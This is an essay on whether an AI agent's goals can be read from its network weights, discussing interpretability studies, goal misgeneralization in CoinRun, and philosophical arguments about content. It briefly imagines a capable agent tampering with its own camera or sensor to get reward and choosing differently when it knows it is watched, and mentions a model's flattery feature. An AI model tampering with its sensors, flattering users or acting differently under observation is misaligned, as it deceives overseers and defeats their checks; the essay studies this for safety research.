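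Heemskerk also has to show that the system would change if the content were different. He imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's, but each gives off its own sound, and the cells that used to respond to shape now respond to the sounds. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces or it recognises them in a new way, and he counts both as changes. By this standard, the corridor agent changes when the engineer swaps its sensors, because it stops finding cheese. The standard includes what a system achieves in the world, so he can say that content makes a difference to the system without implying that anyone could find the difference in its weights.

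Egan would probably answer that the link between a cell's firing and the shape of a face belongs to the ecological component, where it already serves as an explanation without the word "content". She writes that content "doesn't causally explain anything". Heemskerk replies that too many things go together in the world for a list of correlations to explain much. Faces usually come with hands, for example, but hands have nothing to do with recognising a face. He thinks the system itself narrows the list, because it can only represent what its earlier stages can detect and its later stages can use.

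He illustrates this with "grue", a made-up colour that applies to things seen before 2040 if they are green and to things seen after 2040 if they are blue. Until 2040, whatever correlates with green also correlates with grue. But as the philosopher Karen Neander observed, a system without a clock cannot detect grue. Heemskerk adds that even if a neuron carried enough information to work out that something was grue, this would not count if the neurons it connects to could not use the information.

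The weights can help with this narrowing. The zeros on the connections from B show that the corridor agent ignores whatever B responds to. The agent has no clock, so it cannot be seeking cheese only in the mornings. If the sensor behind A cannot distinguish cheddar from brie, the agent cannot be seeking brie in particular. Ruling out brie requires knowledge of the sensor as well as the weights, but the other conclusions require only the wiring and a description of the inputs. An investigator can rule out many candidate goals in this way, but she cannot conclude from what remains that the goal is cheese.

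A reader of Egan's precis of her book *Deflating Mental Representation* asked how scientists could choose the relevant correlations without already interpreting what the system is doing. Egan replied that they start from an ability they want to explain, look for features of the environment that correlate with its successful use, and test hypotheses about which of these features the internal states track. The reader objected that calling something an ability, or a "prey-catching mechanism", is already an interpretation. Egan agreed that scientists describe the thing to be explained in such terms, but denied that the explanation must use them too. The disagreement matters less for reading goals from weights than for the philosophy of mind, because Egan and the reader both start with the animal in its environment, and an investigator who has only a file of weights cannot start there.

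### The mouse that seeks something yellow

The corridor agent's network has a channel that activates only for cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that learns to search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They hold that the mouse is still directed towards cheese, and conclude that a goal need not be completely encoded inside the agent, because the environment partly defines it. They also give the examples of a therapist who tells a client that she is really searching for recognition, and an astronomer who tells an astronaut that she is on her way to Venus, not to the Evening Star as she thinks.

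The three examples support the conclusion to different degrees. The client's brain could encode her wish for recognition without her being aware of it, in which case the therapist has found something inside her that she had missed. The Venus example supports the conclusion better. The Evening Star is the planet Venus, so the astronaut will arrive at Venus whether or not anything in her head connects the two names, and we need astronomy to find out that they name the same thing.

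The mouse's goal can be described in two ways. Suppose that everything yellow in its maze is cheese. Its brain then contains a state that responds to yellow, and nothing more specific. If we add a yellow sponge and a piece of white goat's cheese, and the mouse runs to the sponge, we could say that it was after yellow things all along, or that it wants cheese but recognises it poorly. The second description becomes more plausible if we know that the mouse learned to run towards yellow because it found cheese to eat there. As with the coin machine, we would then be relying on how the mouse got its habits, and that information isn't in its current wiring or its choice of the sponge.

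This also raises the question of how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for instance, whether someone whose goal is to obtain cheese would achieve it by being granted the legal rights to some. The corridor agent stops when it reaches a cell where A is on, so its weights don't show whether eating the cheese is part of the goal. Knowing what A responds to would not settle this either.

### Goals that mention nothing in the world

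It may seem possible to read some goals from the weights alone, because they can be specified exactly without mentioning cheese or anything else that has to exist. A chess player is checkmated if her king is under attack and she has no legal move that ends the attack. A formal proof is finished when every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, and the last line is the theorem. A number in a computer's register is high if it exceeds some threshold.

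The register is the simplest to check. Suppose it holds eight bits and a network drives it to 11111111. If the bits stand for the whole numbers from 0 to 255, this is the highest number, 255. But computers often use two's complement, a convention that includes negative numbers. The same eight bits then stand for −1, and the highest number is 127, written 01111111. Whether the network is aiming for the highest number therefore depends on which convention applies. An investigator could not determine this by exposing the network to the number 127 and seeing what responds. Egan thinks causal theories of content cannot work for numbers, and says there is little point in asking whether a mechanism's states really represent the particular mathematical objects a theory assigns to them.

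The phrase "a given register" raises another problem. The number may be formal, but the register is a piece of hardware in a particular machine. Proofs are similar. If a theorem has a proof, it has one already, so a system can't bring that about. A system can make a certain file contain the proof, or make a certain program accept the file as correct. A bug in the program would make these different goals, and a network that learned by having its proofs checked might be aimed at either. The formal definition of a proof doesn't determine which goal the network has.

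Games are the most favourable case, because their rules have so much structure. Even so, the structure can belong to more than one game. In noughts and crosses, two players take turns to claim squares on a three-by-three board, and the first to claim three in a line wins. In another game, they take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two look unrelated until one writes the numbers on the board:

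| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. A network that plays noughts and crosses perfectly therefore also plays the number game perfectly, with the same weights, once we relabel its nine squares. We could describe its goal as getting three in a line or as getting three numbers that total 15. A mathematician might say these are the same goal in different words, just as all 5,040 labellings of the adding network's tokens gave the same cyclic group. The weights could fix a goal of that abstract kind, but they would not show that the game was being played on a board.

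The same point applies to chess, though chess is much more complicated. Suppose a chess network takes in 768 numbers, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. If we exchange White and Black and flip the board from top to bottom, every rule stays the same except the one about who starts, so the weights alone might not reveal which inputs stand for the white pieces. The same network could also direct warehouse robots that happened to move like chess pieces, and it would then steer towards a state in which a certain robot had nowhere to go. The network may not even contain the definition of checkmate, because the program that runs the game can apply the rules while the network only scores the moves.

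So a chess network does need a key to make it about chess, although this key is easier to guess than most. An engineer who found the unlabelled file would notice the 768 inputs and the units that combine squares a knight's move apart. She would conclude that the network plays chess, because she knows of nothing else with that pattern, and she would almost certainly be right. But her guess would depend on her knowledge of which games people play. The corridor agent's channel A would give her no pattern to recognise, because it is only ever on or off.

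## How do researchers find out what an internal variable stands for, and how much does that settle?

Anyone who can run the corridor agent can find out what channel A responds to by putting cheese in a cell and watching the channel. Trained networks are harder to interpret, because they have thousands of internal variables and nobody decided in advance what any of them would do. A variable that is active for cheese might also be active for butter, and it might have no effect on the rest of the network. So researchers look at both what activates a variable and what it causes. Chalmers finds the same two ideas, information and use, behind many philosophical theories of content.

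### Information, use and error

According to the information principle, an internal state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, neurons that fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view would represent edges at that angle. Theories differ over whether the relevant conditions are the system's present surroundings or those in which it evolved or learned. Researchers apply the principle to an artificial network by observing how its internal states respond to different inputs.

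On the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it leads to. Researchers apply this by intervening, which means changing an internal variable directly and observing the effects. If turning up a variable makes a language model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the variable represents cats. On the classic version of the principle for goals, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a woman walks to a bakery that she believes is open, but it has closed down. She gets no bread, but she would have got some if her belief had been true, so we can say that she wanted bread.

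Information is too easy to find for its presence alone to show what a variable represents. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited she is, as *Use and usability* points out, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Information can also be present in a form that is hard to use. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further to identify it. A researcher with a powerful enough decoder could name the object from those signals but would learn little about what the eye represents.

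Use alone also has a weakness, which Chalmers illustrates with work on the language model GPT-J. Researchers found that a middle layer was especially important when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they adjusted that layer until the model answered "Rome". The adjusted model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit therefore had only some of the effects of a belief that the tower is in Rome.

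Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns information and use into conditions that researchers can test, and adds a condition about error. She considers a network performing a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She then cuts the network at some layer. The part before the cut turns an input s into a list of activations, h(s), and the part after the cut turns h(s) into an output. The activations represent a property Z, such as a word's being a noun or a verb, if they meet three conditions:

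- Information: taken over all the inputs in D, the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

Harding's example is BERT, an early language model, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, this means that the activations for the sentence cause the later layers, working as usual, to process "waltzes" as they would a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if the activations normally carry information about parts of speech and the later layers normally rely on it.

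The condition about error matters because carrying information isn't enough to meet it. *Use and usability* describes a person who puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes and at first reaches left for things on her right. It's natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet it carries as much information about their locations as anyone else's, because each location still produces a distinct state. A similar case in an artificial network would be a variable that tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If the variable is in its "same" state for two different expressions and the network then gives the wrong answer, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the misrepresentation may help explain the mistake.

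Researchers disagree about whether the possibility of error should be a criterion for representation alongside information and use. Chalmers regards it as a check on theories of content more than a way of finding out what the content is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it from its criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt all three of Harding's criteria. The possibility of error is especially important when studying goals, because an agent that walks into a trap by mistake has a different goal from one that was looking for a trap.

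### The cheese channels of a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied both kinds of test to something like a goal. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and either moves one step or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

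The team first studied the network's behaviour by running it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner forked at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model that used only three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance made a difference even after the team allowed for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in the picture, even when the path to it was long.

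They then looked at a layer about halfway through. It has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 channels, and each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly lines up with the maze. As the team moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in channel 55 moved with it. From input-response evidence of this kind, they found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese.

To test whether the network uses this information, they ran it on one maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and inserted them into a run on a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should otherwise make the network act as if its cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the positions differed, and in 11 per cent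 when they matched. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels carry a little information about something else. The 40 per cent is stronger evidence than it looks, because two different positions can call for the same first move, and a network heading for the corner may go there wherever the cheese is.

The team could also steer the network without borrowing activations from another run. When they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze. To measure this in small mazes without cheese, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. This average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so other variables must also track the cheese. Steering the network was harder when the target square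 was far from the route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. The results also fit another description, in which the channels represent where the cheese is and later layers produce the attraction to it. If someone altered a man's memory so that he thought his keys were in the kitchen, he would go to the kitchen, but what he wanted would not have changed. Another of the team's experiments supports this second description. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many cases it behaved as if it could not see any. If the difference had measured the strength of the network's attraction to cheese, we might have expected adding it to increase that attraction, but adding it had no effect.

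The choice of description also determines whether the edited network makes a mistake, even though both descriptions predict that it will walk to an empty square. If channel 55 stands for cheese, the edit makes the channel misrepresent that square as holding cheese. If it stands for "the place to go", there is no error, because the network does go there.

### A language model's map and its next moves

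Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. They looked for information about the whole grid in the model's activations. They trained a probe on activations from three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one cell. The probe predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produces a map.

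A probe with a hidden layer labelled roughly 70 per cent of grid squares correctly, though it often missed walls. Its best score was 75.7 per cent, on 11 by 11 grids, where a probe limited to weighted sums scored 39.1 per cent. The probe with the hidden layer found between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled nearby squares as goals. When the team kept only the square the probe rated most likely to be the goal, that square was on average less than two steps from the real goal.

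A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. The team trained it on 3,000 runs, using the moves the model went on to make as the correct answers. With activations from the end of the model's reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent using activations from before the reasoning and 25 per cent for guessing. Over longer stretches the earlier activations were more useful, although the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of runs. Guessing would do so in about one run in a thousand, but it is a weak baseline when consecutive moves tend to go in the same direction. Larger probes did not consistently do better than smaller ones, which is some evidence that the probes were decoding the route from the model's activations rather than computing it themselves.

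More than half of the agent's mistakes were moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map. Misrepresentation in an agent should look like this, with the activations leading it to act as though a square were the goal when it wasn't.

The team trained the probe to recover the real grid, however, so an error in the decoded map could mean either that the model was mistaken or that the probe misread the model. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent, depending on the size of the grid, were right on the real one, so the model often had better information than the probe recovered. Some of the match may also be luck. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves bring the agent closer, and a mistaken move has a fair chance of being right on a mistaken map. The match was highest, at 88.4 per cent, in grids with few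 walls, and lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in mazes.

There is also no good evidence that the model uses the map. The team tried 456 times to change the agent's behaviour by inserting, at a single layer, activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and every attempt failed. The model's move did change when the team replaced the activations at every layer, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the token just before the answer. But replacing everything at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that any particular variable is the map.

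Even a perfect map would show only where the model placed the goal square, not whether the model was trying to reach it. Chalmers notes that probing does not obviously extend to goals. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples with known answers. Researchers can easily tell which cell holds a wall, but nobody has a comparable list of a network's goals at each moment. In this experiment, the goal came from the prompt, which marked it with the letter G and included an instruction to reach it. The probe for future moves doesn't need a list of goals because it uses the model's behaviour as the known answers, but it recovers only a sequence of moves, and the same sequence can serve many goals.

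### When the examples mislead

A researcher can label a variable only from the inputs she has tried, and the label may not fit others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron or direction in activation space. In one dataset, these sentences seemed to share a simple theme, which suggested a label. In another dataset, the top sentences for the same direction shared a different theme. The team traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

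Two researchers can give the same variable different labels if they study it on different data. Suppose its activation is x + y, where x is 1 for a sentence about sport and 0 for any other, and y is 1 for a question and 0 for any other. In a collection of match reports and recipes with no questions in it, the activation is 1 for the match reports and 0 for the recipes, so one researcher labels the variable "sport". In a collection of questions and statements about chemistry, it is 1 for the questions and 0 for the statements, so her colleague labels it "question". Each label predicts the activations perfectly on the data it came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a model over a distribution of inputs to the extent that it gives the right activations for those inputs, so both labels are faithful over their own collections. The researchers would discover the problem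 if they exchanged data, because each label gives wrong activations on the other collection.

The same difficulty arises with newer methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Chalmers reviews a 2024 study in which Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers considers somewhat questionable. The best-known unit responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers increased its activation, the model constantly talked about the bridge. But other bridges can activate the unit too. Another unit is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people, though Chalmers points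 out that a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

The list of units also depends on the settings researchers choose. The same method can divide a model into a smaller number of coarse features or a larger number of fine ones, and Williams and colleagues note that the field lacks a principled way to choose between the results. They suggest there may be no single correct list, and different divisions may suit different purposes. If so, a goal that shows up as one unit under one setting might be spread over several under another.

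For goals, the best-known case of misleading examples is the CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

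In every training level the coin was at the end, so a variable that responded to the coin would have been active at the same moments as one that responded to the end of the level. A researcher could not have determined which one she had found from any number of training levels. A single level with the coin in the middle distinguishes them. But running past the coin rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis that the agent is after coins. It might be heading for the wall at the end, or for the place where coins usually are, or it might just keep moving right. Testing each possibility requires a different new level, such as one with a wall halfway along or one that ends on the left, and a researcher can build only the levels she thinks of.

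Finding a good coin detector inside the agent would not show that the agent pursues coins either. The network can carry accurate information about coins, perhaps to help judge jumps, while the agent runs past every one of them. An investigator could test this by switching the detector off in a training level. If the agent still ran to the end, its running did not depend on that detector, although another one might have taken over. The maze network, for example, had more cheese-tracking variables than the team had found.

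Interventions of this kind need to remove one piece of information and leave the rest intact, which is hard when two pieces always occur together in the data. A popular method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect some property from the activations, deletes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the property. Suppose a researcher does this for "cheese" with pictures in which all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is. Her classifier may be detecting yellow, and if so, she deletes the information about yellow. If the network then stops approaching cheese, she will conclude that it was using information about cheese. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that the method cannot distinguish a hypothesised content from a confounding one.

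### Cheese, or anything that sets off the variable

The mouse that ran to a yellow sponge had either found what it was after or made a mistake, and a single internal variable can be interpreted in the same two ways. Suppose that, in thorough tests, a variable comes on for 1,000 pieces of cheese and three yellow sponges. An investigator could say that it stands for cheese and was wrong three times, or that it stands for cheese-or-yellow-sponge and was never wrong. The second kind of description will always fit the responses better, because any false alarm can be added to the list of things the variable stands for. If content were whatever fitted the responses best, no variable could misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Williams and colleagues raise the same issue when they ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things.

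Testing more varied inputs gives a longer and more accurate list of triggers, and it can show that "cheese" was a poor guess. If the variable also came on for butter, lemons and yellow paint, "yellow" would be a better label. But testing more objects doesn't show which triggers are hits and which are false alarms. If researchers turn the variable up by hand and the agent walks forward, that doesn't help either, because the agent also walks forward for the sponges.

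What the agent does after reaching an object may be more informative. If it examines a sponge with another sensor and leaves, but stays with cheese, we have some reason to treat the sponges as mistakes, because another part of the system corrects them. The use principle for desires supports this, since approaching the sponge would have brought the agent to cheese if the sponge had been what it seemed to be. An agent that stops at both sponges and cheese gives no such evidence. This was true of the network in the corridor, which stopped wherever A was on.

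Harding's account can also identify mistakes by reference to the task, because her definition of a task includes a measure of how good the outputs are. The maze network received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. If it would receive nothing for reaching a sponge, then acting on a sponge as if it were cheese is a mistake relative to the task. This standard, like the coin machine's, comes from outside the mechanism, either from the people who set the task or from the network's training. The CoinRun agent's task was to get the coin, but if we take its goal from that task, we have to treat running past the coin as a failed attempt to get it, and we can never discover that the agent has learned a different goal.

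### The cheese, its image or the sensor reading

A different ambiguity arises even when only cheese ever activates the variable. Light from the cheese forms an image on a sensor, the sensor produces a number, and the number activates the variable. The variable could stand for the cheese, the image or the number. This is called the distality problem because the candidates lie at different distances from the variable along one causal chain. *Use and usability* describes a real case. Some cells in the part of the brain that first receives visual signals respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If correlation alone determines what a cell represents, such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once.

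An investigator can break the chain at different points and see what the variable does.

| Situation | Cheese there? | Image of cheese? | Sensor on? | Variable active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in good light | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Photograph of cheese | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Short circuit in the sensor | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cheese in the dark | yes | no | no | no |

The variable agrees with the sensor in every row. It had to, because the network receives input only through the sensor, and the same would be true of any variable in any network. If we relied on this experiment alone, we would conclude that every variable stands for sensor readings. No photograph could then fool the agent, because the variable would not represent whether cheese is present.

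Varied inputs are more useful when the same object can affect a variable through several kinds of input. The Golden Gate Bridge unit, for example, responds to both a photograph of the bridge and a sentence about it. One is a set of pixels and the other a string of tokens, so they have almost nothing in common as inputs, and their obvious connection is the bridge. It is therefore hard to describe the unit as standing for any particular pattern of input unless we list all the patterns, which would bring back the disjunction problem. The opposite result is also informative. Chalmers mentions that when researchers edit facts in a language model, "cheese" and "fromage" behave quite separately. An edit that works for one word but not its translation has probably changed something closer to the word than to the food.

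The maze network gets the cheese's location only from a picture, drawn by a program that keeps a record of which square holds the cheese. The cheese appears as a few coloured pixels. If someone painted the same pixels onto an empty square without changing the program's record, the network would presumably go there and get no reward, and nothing in its input would show why. We could describe the network as aimed at the square in the program's record, at the pixels or at the reward. The swaps and edits by Mini and colleagues don't rule out any of these descriptions, because they changed only where the network represented the cheese as being.

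Whether an agent is aimed at cheese, the image of cheese or the sensor reading may make little practical difference if the agent is simple, but it matters if the agent can interfere with its own sensors. Suppose a more capable agent can either walk to some cheese or hold a photograph of cheese in front of its camera, and understands what each action will do. An agent aimed at the image has a reason to pick up the photograph, one aimed at cheese has none, and one aimed at the sensor reading might prefer to cause a short circuit. The three goals lead to the same actions as long as getting cheese is the only way to turn the sensor on. Offering the agent the photograph separates them, but only if the agent understands the offer and doesn't know that someone is watching what it chooses.

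## Could a rich enough structure have only one interpretation?

The maze and grid experiments relied on researchers who knew what their inputs stood for. With a large enough network, such knowledge might be unnecessary. Anyone with an atlas can identify an unlabeled map that shows every fjord and headland of the Norwegian coast, because no other coastline has that shape. Similarly, a large network encodes a vast number of relations among its internal variables, and perhaps only one interpretation of those variables would fit them all. On this view, the adding network and the corridor planner were ambiguous only because they were so small.

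Ramidi and Scharp (2026) defend the idea behind this reply in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They discuss embeddings, which give each word, picture or other item a list of numbers that acts as its position in a space with many dimensions. Training the same embedding twice on the same data produces different numbers for "cat", because each run starts from random values, but the position of "cat" relative to the other words stays much the same. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that an item's meaning lies in its relations to the other items, and that one list of numbers on its own has no meaning.

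### How symmetries disappear

Suppose a structure has 7 items, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is close together or far apart. Two items can trade places without changing the structure if they are close to the same items among the other 5. The chance of this is 1 in 32 for any given pair, and there are 21 pairs, so the structure has on average 21/32, or about 0.66, interchangeable pairs. With 20 items, two items would have to match in their relations to 18 others, and the chance of that is 1 in 262,144. There are 190 pairs, so the average falls to about 0.0007. Rearrangements that move more than two items are even less likely to preserve the structure.

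Mathematicians call a structure rigid if every rearrangement of its items changes some relation, so each item has a role that no other could fill. Large, irregular structures are usually rigid, but size alone doesn't guarantee rigidity. Modular addition is so regular that its numbers can be relabelled without changing any relation, however large the modulus is.

The relations a network learns from text or pictures are probably much less regular than addition, so this part of the reply is plausible. But a rigid structure could still match many different things in the world.

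### Newman's argument

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only structural properties of reality. Newman replied that if we knew only those properties, we would know almost nothing.

Suppose a structure has three items, p, q and r, and one relation, which holds only from p to q and from q to r. The structure is rigid, because p only starts a link, r only ends one, and q does both. We can give any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and Norway, exactly the same structure by defining a relation as a list of where it holds. Here the list would contain only the link from the teapot to the Moon and the link from the Moon to Norway. Putting the three things in any of the other five orders would also work.

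The same trick works for a structure of any size. If it has a million items, we can pair them with any million objects and say that a relation holds between two objects whenever it holds between their partners. We can do this for every relation in the structure, however many there are. So if any relation counts, saying that some things have a certain structure amounts to saying only that there are enough of them. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, and philosophers still cite Newman's article in debates about language models, as in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

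Map readers rule out candidates such as a teapot and the Moon by requiring distances on the paper to correspond to distances on the ground. To do this, they must already have interpreted one of the map's relations, and the paper alone doesn't supply that interpretation.

Even when we fix what the relation means, a rigid structure can match many sets of things. Suppose the link from p to q means that q is the next tallest after p. Three sisters of different heights fit the structure in only one order, but so do three brothers, or three sisters in the house next door. Adding their exact heights would rule out most families, but whether only one remained would depend on which families exist.

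The same is true of the map. We can check that the outline has no symmetries by looking at the paper, but to know that it fits only one coastline, we have to know about every other coastline. If someone built a full-size copy of the Norwegian coast in another ocean, the map would match two coastlines, even though the map itself hadn't changed. We would probably still call it a map of Norway because the surveyors took their measurements there, but that is a fact about the map's history, not its outline.

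### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a whole language, like a list of links, has more than one possible interpretation, even though its words constrain one another in many ways. He shows how to turn an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true into a different one that makes the same sentences true.

Suppose a world contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry. The cat is on the mat, and only the cat is furry. We now change what the words refer to, so that "the cat" refers to the mat, "the mat" to the cherry, and "the cherry" to the cat. To match, "furry" now applies only to the mat, and "on" now holds only from the mat to the cherry. "The cat is on the mat" is still true, because the mat bears the new relation to the cherry. "The cherry is furry" is still false, because "the cherry" now refers to the cat and "furry" applies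 only to the mat. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, however many sentences the language has. Putnam shows that words can be reinterpreted in a way that preserves truth values in every possible situation as well as the actual one.

So even a network that had encoded every truth about the world would have rival interpretations. An obvious objection is that cats, not mats, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answers that "cause" is one more word, and we can reinterpret it like the rest. Many philosophers reject this answer because the objection appeals to the causal link itself, which exists whatever the word "cause" refers to. For example, reinterpreting words doesn't change which objects send light into a camera. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has only the weights, because the weights don't contain the link from the object through the camera to the input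 channel.

David Lewis offered another answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Being a cat is fairly natural, unlike being a cat before noon or a cherry after noon. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to what people say, so "cat" refers to cats even though a shifted interpretation fits equally well. Lewis's answer also deals with Newman's list, because the relation between the teapot, the Moon and Norway is very unnatural.

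Lewis's answer combines structure with a fact about the world that the weights do not record, namely which properties are natural. It doesn't require the network to have had contact with cats, so someone who accepted it could hope to interpret a network from its weights and a list of the world's natural properties, without showing it an input.

Such a reader would still face ties. Cheese and traps are about equally natural, so the reader can't use Lewis's test to decide which of them the corridor planner's first channel stands for. The two liquids in the Twin Earth story are also equally natural, and there the structure can be as rich as a whole human mind. The test could also make goals look more familiar than they are. Suppose training has left an agent aimed at anything yellow near the top right of its picture. A reader who preferred natural properties might decide it was aimed at cheese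 and miss the kind of error that safety researchers most want to find.

### Translating without a dictionary

Whether rich structures have unique matches in practice is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings. Suppose we have an English embedding in which the similarity of "cat" and "dog" is 0.8, that of "dog" and "truck" is 0.2, and that of "cat" and "truck" is 0.1. We also have a Spanish embedding whose rows are numbered instead of labeled with words. For each word or row, we can list its similarities to the other two, highest first.

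| English word | Its similarities | Spanish row | Its similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8, 0.1 | row 3 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| dog | 0.8, 0.2 | row 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| truck | 0.2, 0.1 | row 2 | 0.2, 0.1 |

Row 3 must be the Spanish word for "cat", and we found this without a dictionary. Artetxe and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp describe, used ordered lists of similarities like these to get a rough match between real languages. They then refined the match step by step, allowing only changes that preserve the geometry of the space. The method worked even for languages as different as English and Finnish.

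Conneau, Lample and colleagues had used another approach in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They adjusted the vectors of one language until a second network, trained to tell the two languages apart, could no longer do so. They then used words that had ended up close together as a provisional dictionary to improve the match. Some words are moderately close to many others by chance, so the method would repeatedly offer them as translations. The team corrected for this by reducing similarities in crowded parts of the space. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the resulting translations equalled or beat those of methods that were given a dictionary, for pairs such as English and Spanish.

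These results support the reply. A word embedding is a table of numbers fixed by training, like the first layer of the adding network. A reader who knew only English could often work out which row of an unlabelled Finnish table meant "cheese" without observing how any network responded to any input.

But the methods succeed partly because they consider so few ways of matching the tables. They pair similarity in one language with similarity in the other, and some allow little more than a rotation of the space. Newman's argument implies that if they allowed any mapping, any table would match any other of the same size. The two tables also come from people who live on the same planet and write about much the same things. Ramidi and Scharp ask whether the shared structure reflects human brains or conditions on Earth, in which case it might not extend to every system that represents the world.

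The match also gives a translation without connecting either word to an object. Ramidi and Scharp note that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have almost identical places in their embeddings, near the words for serpents and monsters. An English speaker can learn what the Portuguese word means from this match because she already understands the English one, even though dragons don't exist. If nobody understood either language, matching the embeddings would not show what the words in either language mean.

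### Sentences and pictures

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) extended the approach from words to whole texts with a method called vec2vec. As Ramidi and Scharp report, it takes vectors that an unknown model has produced from unknown texts and translates them into another model's space, without any examples of the same text in both spaces. It learns a common space for converting vectors in both directions, and it is trained so that a vector translated into the other space and back ends up close to where it started. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. They kept enough information for the team to infer facts about the original texts and partly reconstruct them.

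This comes close to reading content from unlabelled numbers, but the numbers are embeddings, not weights. The unknown model produced them from real texts, and vec2vec needs many of them. An investigator who had only the weights would first have to run the model on suitable inputs, and she would need its input code to choose them.

Matching text to pictures is harder. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a vision model to a language model with no paired examples. Ramidi and Scharp report up to 100 per cent accuracy on a set of ten classes, which is small enough to try every combination. They report 51.1 per cent for a more practical version on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such results come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic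 data.

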